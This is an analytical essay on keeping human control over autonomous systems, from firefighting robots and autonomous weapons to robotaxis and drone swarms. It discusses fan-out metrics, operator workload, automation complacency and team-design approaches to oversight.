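EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the comparison was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. 박 adds a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases, while the physicians in the study were internists and generalists. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be more informative on both points.

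Even with those limits, the gap is too large for us to accept a general rule that people judge hard cases better than machines do. Anyone who wants a general physician to overrule such a system on a difficult diagnosis needs a reason other than the physician's accuracy.

The results are less informative about situations that nobody foresaw. A benchmark case needs a known answer to be scored, so somebody has already diagnosed the patient. A disease that medicine has never described, or a patient whose condition changed while the panel was debating, would be a different test. People may still have an advantage in such situations, but anyone who claims this should have to demonstrate it for the job in question, because the same claim about hard diagnoses turned out to be wrong for general physicians.

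### Skill at a task and authority over values

Suppose MAI-DxO finds a cancer that a doctor missed and recommends surgery. The patient refuses because they would rather have a shorter life without the operation. The system is better at diagnosing the disease than the patient is, but the decision is still the patient's because their authority doesn't depend on diagnostic skill.

The warehouse commander is in a similar position. A robot may estimate more accurately than any firefighter that one casualty has a 70% chance of surviving a rescue and the other 40%. That estimate does not settle whether to go first for the casualty with the better odds or for the other, who is a child. Making an accurate estimate takes skill, but choosing whom to rescue first depends on which reasons should count, and on who is entitled to decide that and answer for it. Even a robot that estimates perfectly could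 make the choice on grounds that the brigade rejects.

The ICRC similarly holds that machines may carry out technical tasks in an attack, but people must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's part in it is good enough for that purpose. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places some duties expressly on those who plan or decide on an attack. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Better predictions of both help a commander apply this rule, but they do not determine how much harm is excessive.

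Separating facts from decisions is harder in practice, because whoever supplies the facts can steer the decision. A commander who sees only "70%" and "40%" may always approve the higher number without considering anything else. A machine might also apply a brigade's values more consistently than a commander who has been awake for 20 hours. In that case, the brigade could reasonably adopt a rule for choosing among casualties and let the robots follow it. The brigade would keep its authority as long as people chose the rule, understood its consequences and could withdraw it in time.

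So the argument works better if supporters replace its third premise, that people cope better. They can say instead that someone has to decide which values count, and that this authority belongs to people whether or not they are the most skilled at the task. The medical results don't contradict this version. It justifies less human control, though, because it gives people the final say on goals and limits but not every decision along the way.

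### Limits on where autonomous weapons may operate

The argument already shapes proposals for controlling autonomous weapons. The person who activates one does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. It thinks they can do this only under strict constraints that "limit the number of potential outcomes". Since nobody can prepare a weapon for everything, the ICRC would reduce the disturbances, in the terms of Ashby's law, by confining the weapon to places where less can happen.

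The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon altogether: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others, it proposes these restrictions:

- The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature.
- Its users must limit how long it operates, over what area, and how many times it can engage a target.
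- They may use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off. Where this is not feasible, it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

Armed forces already observe many of these limits. They mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and an operator can intervene in almost all cases. Van Diggelen and colleagues discuss the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles for two hours looking for a radar with a particular signature and attacks it without further instructions. Because of the time limit, its user has to predict only the next two hours. Its designers did not intend it for unpredictable surroundings such as cities.

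Mines are the main exception, and their history shows that limits can fall short. A 1907 treaty required some sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Rules from 1996 called for fences, monitoring and limits on how long land mines could stay active. Most states decided that this was not enough for mines that a person could set off, and in 1997 they agreed to ban these anti-personnel mines outright.

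Most of the ICRC's restrictions take effect before anyone activates the weapon, and only the last requires somebody to watch it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article for a military readership, puts more weight on supervision. It argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, so autonomous weapons may have to operate at human speed. That is reasonable for a munition searching for targets over land, but it would defeat the purpose of a ship's gun that has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. For such a gun, limiting the targets and using it only over empty sea are more useful than slowing it down.

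### The 2026 talks at the United Nations

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called on states to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal on 25 August 2026 and warned that machines were close to targeting people autonomously, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

States missed the deadline. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and that powers including the United States and Russia blocked an agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or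 were open to negotiating one. The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether it will be binding.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the conference's last night from the point of view of someone who wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

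This outcome leaves the case for keeping people in control about as strong as it was before the conference, because the dispute was about whether states need new binding rules rather than human control itself. According to Jurist, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most of the other governments replied that the existing rules were not written for automated targeting.

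### Two meanings of "more control"

Van Diggelen and colleagues come close to the argument's conclusion, but they say only that more direct control "may" suit unpredictable, risky tasks. They want a compelling reason before a team moves to less direct forms, because those forms need a far more sophisticated system. Less direct control also takes more foresight. Someone who gives a robot instructions beforehand has to imagine every morally important situation it could meet. Someone who gives it only a goal must also understand how it will turn that goal into actions. Both become harder as the surroundings become less predictable. The advice is based on an analysis of what each form of control demands, not on an experiment. The analysis gives good reason to distrust instructions given in advance, but it does not establish that a person in direct control will do well.

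"More control" can mean more *authority*, where people decide more of the questions about goals, limits and values, and can change their decisions in time. It can also mean more hands-on *involvement*, where people do more of the steering, checking and approving themselves.

The premises support giving people more authority. If unforeseen situations raise questions that nobody settled beforehand, and a machine may decide them on the wrong grounds, then people need the power to decide those questions and to revise the limits they set earlier, even where the machine is better at the task.

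Complexity justifies more human involvement only if the person at the controls can notice a new situation, understand it and respond in time, and do all this better than the machine would. That is sometimes true, and may be for someone controlling a single drone over a village. But a more complex, faster-moving setting gives the person more to notice and less time to act, and human attention does not expand to match. So whether hands-on control helps has to be checked for each task.

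In the warehouse, a commander can even have more authority over the rescue while being less involved in it. The commander could require the robots to get approval before choosing between casualties, but let them find their own way through the building. A commander who insists on driving one robot through the smoke by camera is far more involved, but may not notice that another robot has found two people and is already dragging one of them out.

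## How much one person can supervise

Approving a robot's actions, like steering it by camera, takes the commander's attention away from the rest of the team. Suppose the brigade, worried about the warehouse's layout, orders every robot to stop at each door until the commander approves. Each check is sensible on its own, but while the commander studies one doorway, another robot is standing at a different door with fire coming up behind it. The commander can leave it waiting, perhaps until it is too late, or approve its entry without looking. Control takes both time and knowledge, so beyond some point each extra check leaves the commander with less control. That point depends on how often the robots need a person and for how long.

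### Neglect time and fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by the computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, starts from the idea that a robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long the user can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Their example is a simple robot that drives in one compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Enlarging the terrain does not change the robot's neglect time, but packing the trees and rocks more closely shortens it.

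*Interaction time* (IT) is how long a person needs to bring the robot back to good performance. People usually spend most of it thinking rather than pressing buttons. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that someone returning to a robot must first work out what it is doing, and its performance may keep falling in the meantime.

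These two times give the *fan-out* (FO), an upper limit on the number of identical, independent robots that one person can direct effectively:

FO = NT/IT + 1

One person can supervise up to NT/IT + 1 robots, where IT is the time it takes to help one robot and NT is the time that robot can then work before it needs help again. During NT, the person can help NT/IT other robots, and the 1 counts the robot they helped first.

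In an invented example, each robot can search a clear warehouse floor for 90 seconds before it needs 15 seconds of the commander's help. The commander can help six other robots in those 90 seconds, so the fan-out is 7. If smoke fills the building and fallen shelves block the aisles, each robot gets stuck after 30 seconds and the commander needs 30 seconds to make sense of its camera picture, so the fan-out drops to 2. If the robots could handle ordinary obstacles themselves and report only exceptions, with a short description of the problem, they might run for 60 seconds in the same smoke and then need 15 seconds of help. The fan-out would then be 5.

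Each robot takes up IT seconds of the commander's time in every NT + IT, so we can also work out how busy four robots would keep the commander:

| | NT | IT | Fan-out | Commander's time needed for four robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear floor** | 90 s | 15 s | 7 | 57% |
| **Smoke** | 30 s | 30 s | 2 | 200% |
| **Smoke, exceptions only** | 60 s | 15 s | 5 | 80% |

In the smoke, four robots need twice as much attention as the commander has. Requiring them to ask at every door would further shorten their neglect time, which is how long each can work without attention. The commander could pull two robots out or let all four do more by themselves, but doesn't have enough attention to supervise all four more closely.

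Even the fan-out figure is optimistic, because a person working at that limit has no free time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. On the clear floor, seven robots would take up all of the commander's time and five would take up 71% of it, so four is a more realistic number. In the smoke, with exception reports, it would be three.

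Measured fan-out can be low. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a value of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. The planning robot made the person's job easier, but not enough to let them run a third robot.

Designers can also raise neglect time in ways that don't help. Olsen and Goodrich note that a user can ignore a slower robot for longer because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes longer to reach its target. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might run for a long time unaided, but writing the instructions could take more time than they saved. Distrust lowers neglect time, because users who distrust a robot step in sooner than they need to.

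A more serious limitation for questions of control is that neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If the brigade measures only search speed, a fast robot counts as performing well even if it drags out the wrong casualty first. Fan-out is then the number of robots that can keep searching, which may be many more than the commander can keep control of. A stricter standard shortens neglect time and so lowers fan-out.

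### Robots that wait

The basic formula assumes that a person attends to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add *waiting time* (WT), during which a machine needs attention and does not get it:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the robots that report only exceptions each wait an average of 15 seconds for the operator's attention, the number one person can supervise (the fan-out) drops from 5 to 3. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that anything is wrong.

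Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulation where each of 12 people supervised four unmanned aircraft on an attack mission. Most of the participants were military personnel or officer trainees. The aircraft flew their planned routes, and the operator replanned when threats or targets changed. Each person used one of four versions of the software:

- The *manual* version showed the schedule as a table of text.
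- The *passive* version turned the table into a timeline.
- The *active* version also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested how to relieve them.
- The *superactive* version used the timeline, and armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

An aircraft waited 35 seconds on average when it had to queue behind another, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% for the superactive version and by up to 67% for the others.

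The active version did worst in the hard sessions, although its designers meant it to reduce workload. Its users spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule that the computer kept commenting on, and they lost track of the aircraft.

With only three people per version, the differences between versions are uncertain. The software also counted a problem as unnoticed when the operator was doing nothing else it could record, so it may have misclassified someone who was thinking about what to do. Still, the gap between 35 and 264 seconds is large enough to suggest that a brigade should worry at least as much about what the commander fails to notice as about how fast they work.

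### When every machine asks at once

All these formulas use averages, which can make a workload look manageable. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from measurements of a single robot, that one person overseeing ten robots as they learn to handle objects, and sometimes need rescuing, would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be. It suggests staggering the robots' work and pausing only the one that needs help.

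Staggering works when the robots' problems are unrelated. On the clear warehouse floor, each robot needs the commander for 15 seconds out of every 105, or one seventh of the time. If their needs were independent, all four would need help at once for 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7 of the time, or about 1.5 seconds per hour. But if a burst pipe fills every aisle with steam, all four will stop within moments of each other. At 30 seconds per robot, the last one waits a minute and a half before the commander looks at it. The fan-out calculated the day before didn't account for this delay, because it treated the robots' problems as independent.

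This happened to Waymo's fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A power cut put out traffic lights across the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) says the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point.

Waymo's cars drive themselves but can ask remote staff questions. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. During a power outage one Saturday, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. Requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

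Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten staff answer requests from cars, and each request takes one person 30 seconds. Together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests a minute come in on an ordinary day, few cars wait long. If an outage raises that to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes.

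Waymo had introduced the requests for human confirmation as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. They had worked in smaller outages, but in this emergency they led to blocked streets. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, considered this an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Each car may have behaved reasonably when it stopped to ask, but the company had let many cars depend on the same people at the same time.

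Two more of the fan-out formula's assumptions did not hold during the outage. The first is that one robot's performance doesn't depend on another's, but a commentary at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if they handle each request separately. The second is that the person can reach the machine. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of frozen cars could get in the way in an earthquake or fire.

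Waymo responded by reducing human involvement. It began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions without working traffic lights "more decisively". Engineers therefore decide in advance what remote staff would have decided in real time. This should shorten the queue, but if the new rule is wrong for some junction, fewer people will be checking. Missy Cummings, who helped devise the formula with waiting time, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the outage highlighted the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. The two responses are compatible, since a regulator could ask a company to demonstrate what its fleet does when half the cars request help at once and nobody answers.

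Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory adapted fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, into a model that tracks an operator's workload as it changes (*Dynamic Operator Overload*, 2014). This is closer to what a commander needs than a fixed number of robots, but a sudden failure that affects several robots at once can overload the operator before any warning helps.

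### One commander and a hundred robots

The fan-out formula also assumes that each robot needs its own instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) notes that the operator's effort then grows in proportion to the number of robots, and that earlier research put the limit at eight to twelve. Giving one command to a whole group divides the interaction time among its robots. If the warehouse commander needs 15 seconds to send five robots to search a floor, the interaction time is 3 seconds per robot. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, the formula gives a fan-out of 21.

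The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this on a large scale in its OFFSET programme. In November 2021, at the army's mock town for urban training at Fort Campbell, two commanders mostly took turns directing a swarm of small drones and ground vehicles. They had to gather intelligence and find a high-value target while simulated enemies and explosives disabled vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

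The commanders wore virtual-reality headsets and could not see the real robots. They launched plans the team had prepared and added orders, such as surveying a particular building. Software could choose the vehicles for each order, and the vehicles found their own routes. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University.

The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. The average was about 47 on a scale where 60 or more meant overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range.

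Overload did not depend only on the number of robots. The longest spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, during a communications failure, while the commander was struggling to issue orders to a restarted system with 30 simulated vehicles. The day before, when visitors came to watch, the commander launched as many of the 91 real vehicles as possible, and many blocked each other. Commanders usually waited for the vehicles to resolve this themselves, but this one stepped in early to get the swarm moving. During the 35-minute visit, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with under 5% afterwards.

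Workload also rose when the commanders had to pick vehicles one by one. In one exercise that mixed real and simulated drones, a commander had to select only simulated ones, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. That commander felt "red lined", and one of the two commanders said that choosing vehicles by hand left no attention for higher-level tasks. This is good evidence that closer involvement with individual machines can take attention away from directing the whole team, though the extra care served a purpose here, because the software would readily have launched the wrong drones.

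Adding a second commander had mixed effects. In the last shift, the two commanders divided the town between them. One found the work lighter, but the other found it heavier because they had to talk more and work out who had caused what near the boundary.

The headline result has several limitations. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but they were not all active at once, and 30 of the vehicles available were simulated. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and other people changed batteries and watched for danger. The job was mostly visual, but the headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from the average in a model of someone supervising a single drone. The true share of overload could well be higher than 3%.

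The study also measured workload, not control, and a commander can have a low workload without being in control. At one point the position reports were at least half a minute late, and the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said. The commander had authority over the whole swarm and could still send instructions, but did not know where the vehicles were.

### Watching machines that seldom fail

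Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency reduce situation awareness, just as overload does. A commander whose robots have searched 50 buildings without a mistake has little reason to keep checking them, and is then poorly prepared to take over when one goes wrong.

The engineer Mica Endsley argues that adding automation and making it more reliable leaves the people who oversee it less aware of what is going on and less able to take over. She calls this the automation conundrum. Over years, supervisors may also lose the skill to do the work themselves.

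More reliable robots can still make a brigade safer, even if its commander monitors them less closely. Suppose a brigade's robots make 100 dangerous mistakes a year and the commander catches 80, so 20 get through. Better robots make only 10, but the commander now pays less attention and catches just 4, so 6 get through. Fewer mistakes get through, but the share the commander catches has fallen from 80% to 40%, so the brigade can no longer count on the commander to catch most of them. As machines improve, human monitoring becomes a weaker safeguard, and a brigade that relies on it should check how well it still works.

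### Do taller trees fall harder?

Researchers disagree about whether experiments support Endsley. The main evidence in her favour is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine takes over. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues), which shares three authors with the meta-analysis, summarises the findings. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

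Few of the studies involved real operators doing complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model, which predicts that people handle automation failures worse as the degree of automation increases. Licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator followed realistic procedures, using a computerised procedure system at several degrees of automation. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, and the expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

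Wickens and colleagues object that the failure in the simulator was a plant valve that did not close, while the assistant that guided the crew through the procedure kept working. A crew with a working assistant might well handle a stuck valve better, just as a commander with four good robots can handle a collapsed staircase better. But we can't infer from this how either would cope if the assistant gave a wrong instruction or a robot reported an occupied room as empty.

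They also question what the study measured. Its test of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were, but someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the benefit side of the trade-off either. With eight crews in each condition, it may have missed real differences in how they handled the failure. Operators' answers about being out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect.

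Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Other nuclear research supports the opposite view. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, and found that the more automated ones lowered mental workload but also lowered situation awareness. So the type of workplace alone probably does not explain the disagreement.

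The results seem to differ mainly because different things failed. The meta-analysis measured what happens when people lose help they have come to depend on, while the simulator study measured how well people handle trouble when they still have that help, so both results can be right. Expertise may matter too, since licensed crews know their plant, work together and can catch each other's lapses, whereas a laboratory volunteer usually learns a new task in an hour or two and does it alone. The simulator study had no comparison group of novices, so it cannot separate the effect of expertise from the other explanations.

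The meta-analysis is more relevant to supervising autonomous teammates, even though its evidence comes from simpler tasks, because a commander needs to know whether they would notice that a robot was wrong. It is safer to assume that some of the effect carries over to real work until someone tests expert crews with automation that misleads them and asks them about the actual state of the plant or building. How much carries over is unknown, but a brigade could learn something about its own crews by having one robot report a false all-clear during an exercise.

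## The argument that team design can preserve control

A commander who cannot watch four robots in thick smoke can still decide what they should achieve, what they must not do and when they have to ask. People who think that machines can take on more work without humans losing control start from this possibility. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can control a team through its goals, its limits and the way it divides the work, without directing each action.
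2. Machines can deal with fast local changes by themselves.
3. Machines can tell when a case goes beyond what they are able or allowed to handle, and can then involve a person.
4. That person is still able to respond.
5. A team can therefore keep both human control and success at its task while machines do more.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Even with good goals, the robots can't rescue anyone if they get stuck at the first fallen shelf. If they never ask the commander about a hard choice, the commander learns of it only after they have made it. If they ask a commander who has lost track of the search, the answer may be no better than a guess.

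### Control as a product of the team

In the journal *AI and Ethics*, Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervision becomes a less adequate form of control as AI systems become more capable. They focus mainly on foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Such a model works too fast for a person to follow. It can also respond differently to the same input, so a supervisor may not know what abnormal behaviour looks like. Yet it depends on people more than older automation did, because somebody has to prompt it, check the output and try again.

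Tsamados and colleagues use the term *negative control* for the supervisor's usual job of correcting a machine when something goes wrong, such as calling a robot back from a burning staircase. They want more *positive control*, in which people help shape what the machine does throughout the work. For example, a person might tell the robots during the search that the night guard often naps in the boiler room, then change the plan when one of them reports that the corridor there has collapsed. On this view, control comes from people and machines working together rather than from the supervisor alone.

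This kind of teamwork has four requirements. People and machines need a shared understanding of the task and of each other's limits, and they need to tell each other when something changes. They also need conventions, which develop as they work together repeatedly, and commitments they can rely on. For example, if a robot commits to holding a fire door open and then moves away, the commander knows at once that something is wrong.

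The argument against supervision is stronger than the argument for teamwork. If a model is too opaque to supervise, people will also find it hard to reach a shared understanding of the task with it, and Tsamados and colleagues concede that this requirement is probably the most difficult for foundation models to meet. They also acknowledge that research on human-machine teams has focused on performance and paid little attention to control. O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 experiments and found that most took place in laboratories, with simulations and computer games. Tsamados and colleagues therefore present their proposal as a hypothesis that needs much more testing in real settings.

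### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman also thinks people can keep control as machines do more, but he doesn't think of the machines as team members. He illustrates his separate axes for automation and human control with four ways of giving a hospital patient morphine:

| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Little patient control** | A drip delivers a fixed dose. | Software chooses the dose from sensor data, which do not show how much pain the patient feels. |
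| **Much patient control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for more, and a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes helps to prevent an overdose. | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease, prevents overdoses and explains the limits. |

Shneiderman prefers a pain-relief pump that combines a high level of patient control with a high level of automation. He would have staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of these pumps. The design works because only the patient can feel the pain, while the software can keep track of safe doses.

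The pump is a good counterexample to the claim that more automation must mean less control, but it doesn't show that every task allows both. Shneiderman makes exceptions for airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons, which have to act before anyone could intervene. He also says that combining automation and control in complex, poorly understood tasks is still at the research frontier. Lifts, another of his successful examples, benefit from standardised shafts, which have no equivalent in an environment like a burning warehouse.

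The exceptions look different if we count control exercised beforehand, which *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes from control in real time. Nobody controls an airbag during a crash, but engineers had a great deal of prior control because they decided years earlier how violent a collision must be to set it off. *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (Van Diggelen, 2019) similarly counts policy, training and organisational design as ways to influence an AI system, even days before it acts. But people also need to predict what the system and its surroundings will do, which engineers can do for an airbag because crashes are alike in the ways that matter, but which is much harder when a robot enters an unfamiliar building.

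### Command by intent

Armies have long controlled people through goals and limits. Under command by intent, a commander states an operation's purpose and intended result but lets subordinates choose the method, so they can adapt when the situation changes or the radio fails.

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe two briefings that help ensure subordinates have understood. In a *confirmation briefing*, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and outline their tasks. In a *back briefing*, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including their routes, the risks and any resources they still need. The commander can correct misunderstandings before anyone acts on them.

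Instructions to a machine can also miss the commander's intent. If the fire commander tells the robots to bring out as many people as possible, a robot might carry out four office workers who could have walked and leave a fifth pinned under a shelf. In a back briefing before they enter, the robots could show the commander which rooms they will search first and whom they will move if they find several people. The commander would see that they plan to take the easiest rescues first, and could change the instruction. But the briefing won't reveal a problem that the commander hasn't thought of and the robots' plan doesn't cover.

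The comparison with soldiers fails because a commander can learn less from what a robot says. Madison and colleagues point out that soldiers share doctrine and training that help others predict what they will do, and that a commander can ask them to explain their reasoning. An AI system may be opaque and may change its behaviour as it learns. A soldier who restates the intent correctly has probably understood it, but the software that produces a robot's fluent summary may not be the software that chooses which corridor to enter. The brigade would learn more from a drill in which the robot finds both a person who can walk and a person who is trapped than from the summary. A robot also cannot answer for what it does, whereas a soldier can refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for obeying one.

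Command can also break down among people who share years of training. At the Battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and an American attack aircraft fired on US Marines by mistake. In 2015, poor intelligence and communication led US forces to mistake a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban target and bomb it, killing 42 people. Madison and colleagues therefore describe commanders' control over today's operations as "acceptable, albeit not absolute".

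A robot may also receive conflicting requests. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, propose that a machine should put shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the local goals of the person working beside it. If the commander has told a robot to search and a firefighter at the door wants it to carry a hose, the robot should keep searching. This protects the commander's control by reducing the firefighter's, so the brigade should explain the rule to its crews before they work with the robots.

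### Eight orders for 64 disturbances

Control through goals only works if the robots can handle what happens between orders. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, eight responses are not enough for 64 different disturbances, so a commander with only eight orders must rely on the robots to supply more responses. Each order could put a robot into a different mode with eight local responses of its own. For example, an order to search the east wing might let the robot go around an obstacle, climb over it or push it aside. The team would then have 8 × 8 = 64 responses, which can cover up to 64 disturbances.

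In terms of entropy, the commander and the robot each contribute 3 bits of choice, which together match the 6 bits of uncertainty in 64 equally likely disturbances. This is amplified regulation, which Ashby compared to a crane whose driver moves a small lever while another source of power does the lifting.

In practice the team may cover fewer than 64 disturbances, because the commander has to recognise which order the situation calls for and the robot has to pick the right response within it. The responses also have to differ between orders. If two of the eight responses, such as stopping and calling for help, are the same under every order, the team has only 2 + 8 × 6 = 50 different responses.

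The robot's 3 bits come from its own sensors and from the responses its engineers gave it, so they never pass through the commander. The commander knows that the robot is searching the east wing, but not whether it is climbing over a shelf or pushing it aside. This doesn't reduce the commander's control if any of the eight responses would be acceptable. But if a casualty may be lying behind the shelf, the commander cares whether the robot pushes it aside. Delegation therefore preserves control only if the limits prevent the robot from making such decisions itself, and someone has to work out those limits for each order.

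### Observability, predictability and directability

Robots may be too brittle to deal with local changes by themselves. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, found this when they entered the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 DARPA competition to encourage the development of robots for disaster work. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which in one task had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. Johnson and colleagues tried to automate the grasp with a script that replayed a successful attempt. But the robot sometimes misplaced its hand and could not check its own grip, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team decided that the script was too brittle.

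Their solution came from *coactive design*, a method that treats people and robots as interdependent. It asks designers to provide three properties, all of which work in both directions:

- **Observability** means that team members can see the relevant facts about each other, the task and the surroundings. The commander can see that a robot has stopped and that smoke has blocked its camera, and the robot has a signal that the commander is busy.
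- **Predictability** means that team members act in ways that others can rely on when making their own plans. If the robots always leave by the north staircase when the temperature passes a set limit, the commander can send firefighters up the south one.
- **Directability** means that team members can influence what the others do. The commander can order a robot out or mark a blocked door on its map, and the robot can warn the commander that a ceiling is sagging.

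Designers should provide enough of each property for how the team will work together. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The earlier work *How to make automated systems team players* argues that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. It observes that many systems perform adequately only because people work around the machines' poor communication.

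Johnson's team changed the script so that the operator could preview each step and then modify, repeat or skip it. Over five attempts at the hose task, the team ran 50 scripts, and only half finished without intervention. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered every time. It won the competition with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up.

This is encouraging evidence that people can rescue brittle automation if they can see what it is doing and redirect it. It is weaker evidence for the method, because Johnson and colleagues were assessing their own design and better walking software may also have helped them win. The operator also gave a single robot a great deal of attention, pausing its scripts an average of nine times and correcting them seven times in each attempt of up to 30 minutes. A fire commander could hardly do that for four robots at once, so the competition does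 little to support the premise that machines can deal with local changes by themselves.

### Knowing when to ask

A robot that handles ordinary obstacles by itself still has to recognise the unusual ones. Johnson and colleagues describe a robot from earlier work by Fong that could avoid obstacles but wasn't always sure which ones it could drive through. When it was uncertain, it sent a picture to a person's handheld device and asked whether it could drive through, yes or no. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided itself.

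This prevents a queue of waiting robots, but it isn't suitable for every question. A robot may reasonably guess whether it can cross a pile of rubble, but it shouldn't choose between two casualties just because the commander was busy. The brigade might instead tell it to stay with both and keep calling for help, even though one of them could die because of the delay.

A more serious objection is that a robot may not ask for help because it has mistaken an unusual case for a routine one. Tsamados and colleagues describe foundation models as unable to identify and communicate their own limitations. Developers can set a threshold for when a system should ask for help, but that threshold may be too strict or too permissive for real conditions.

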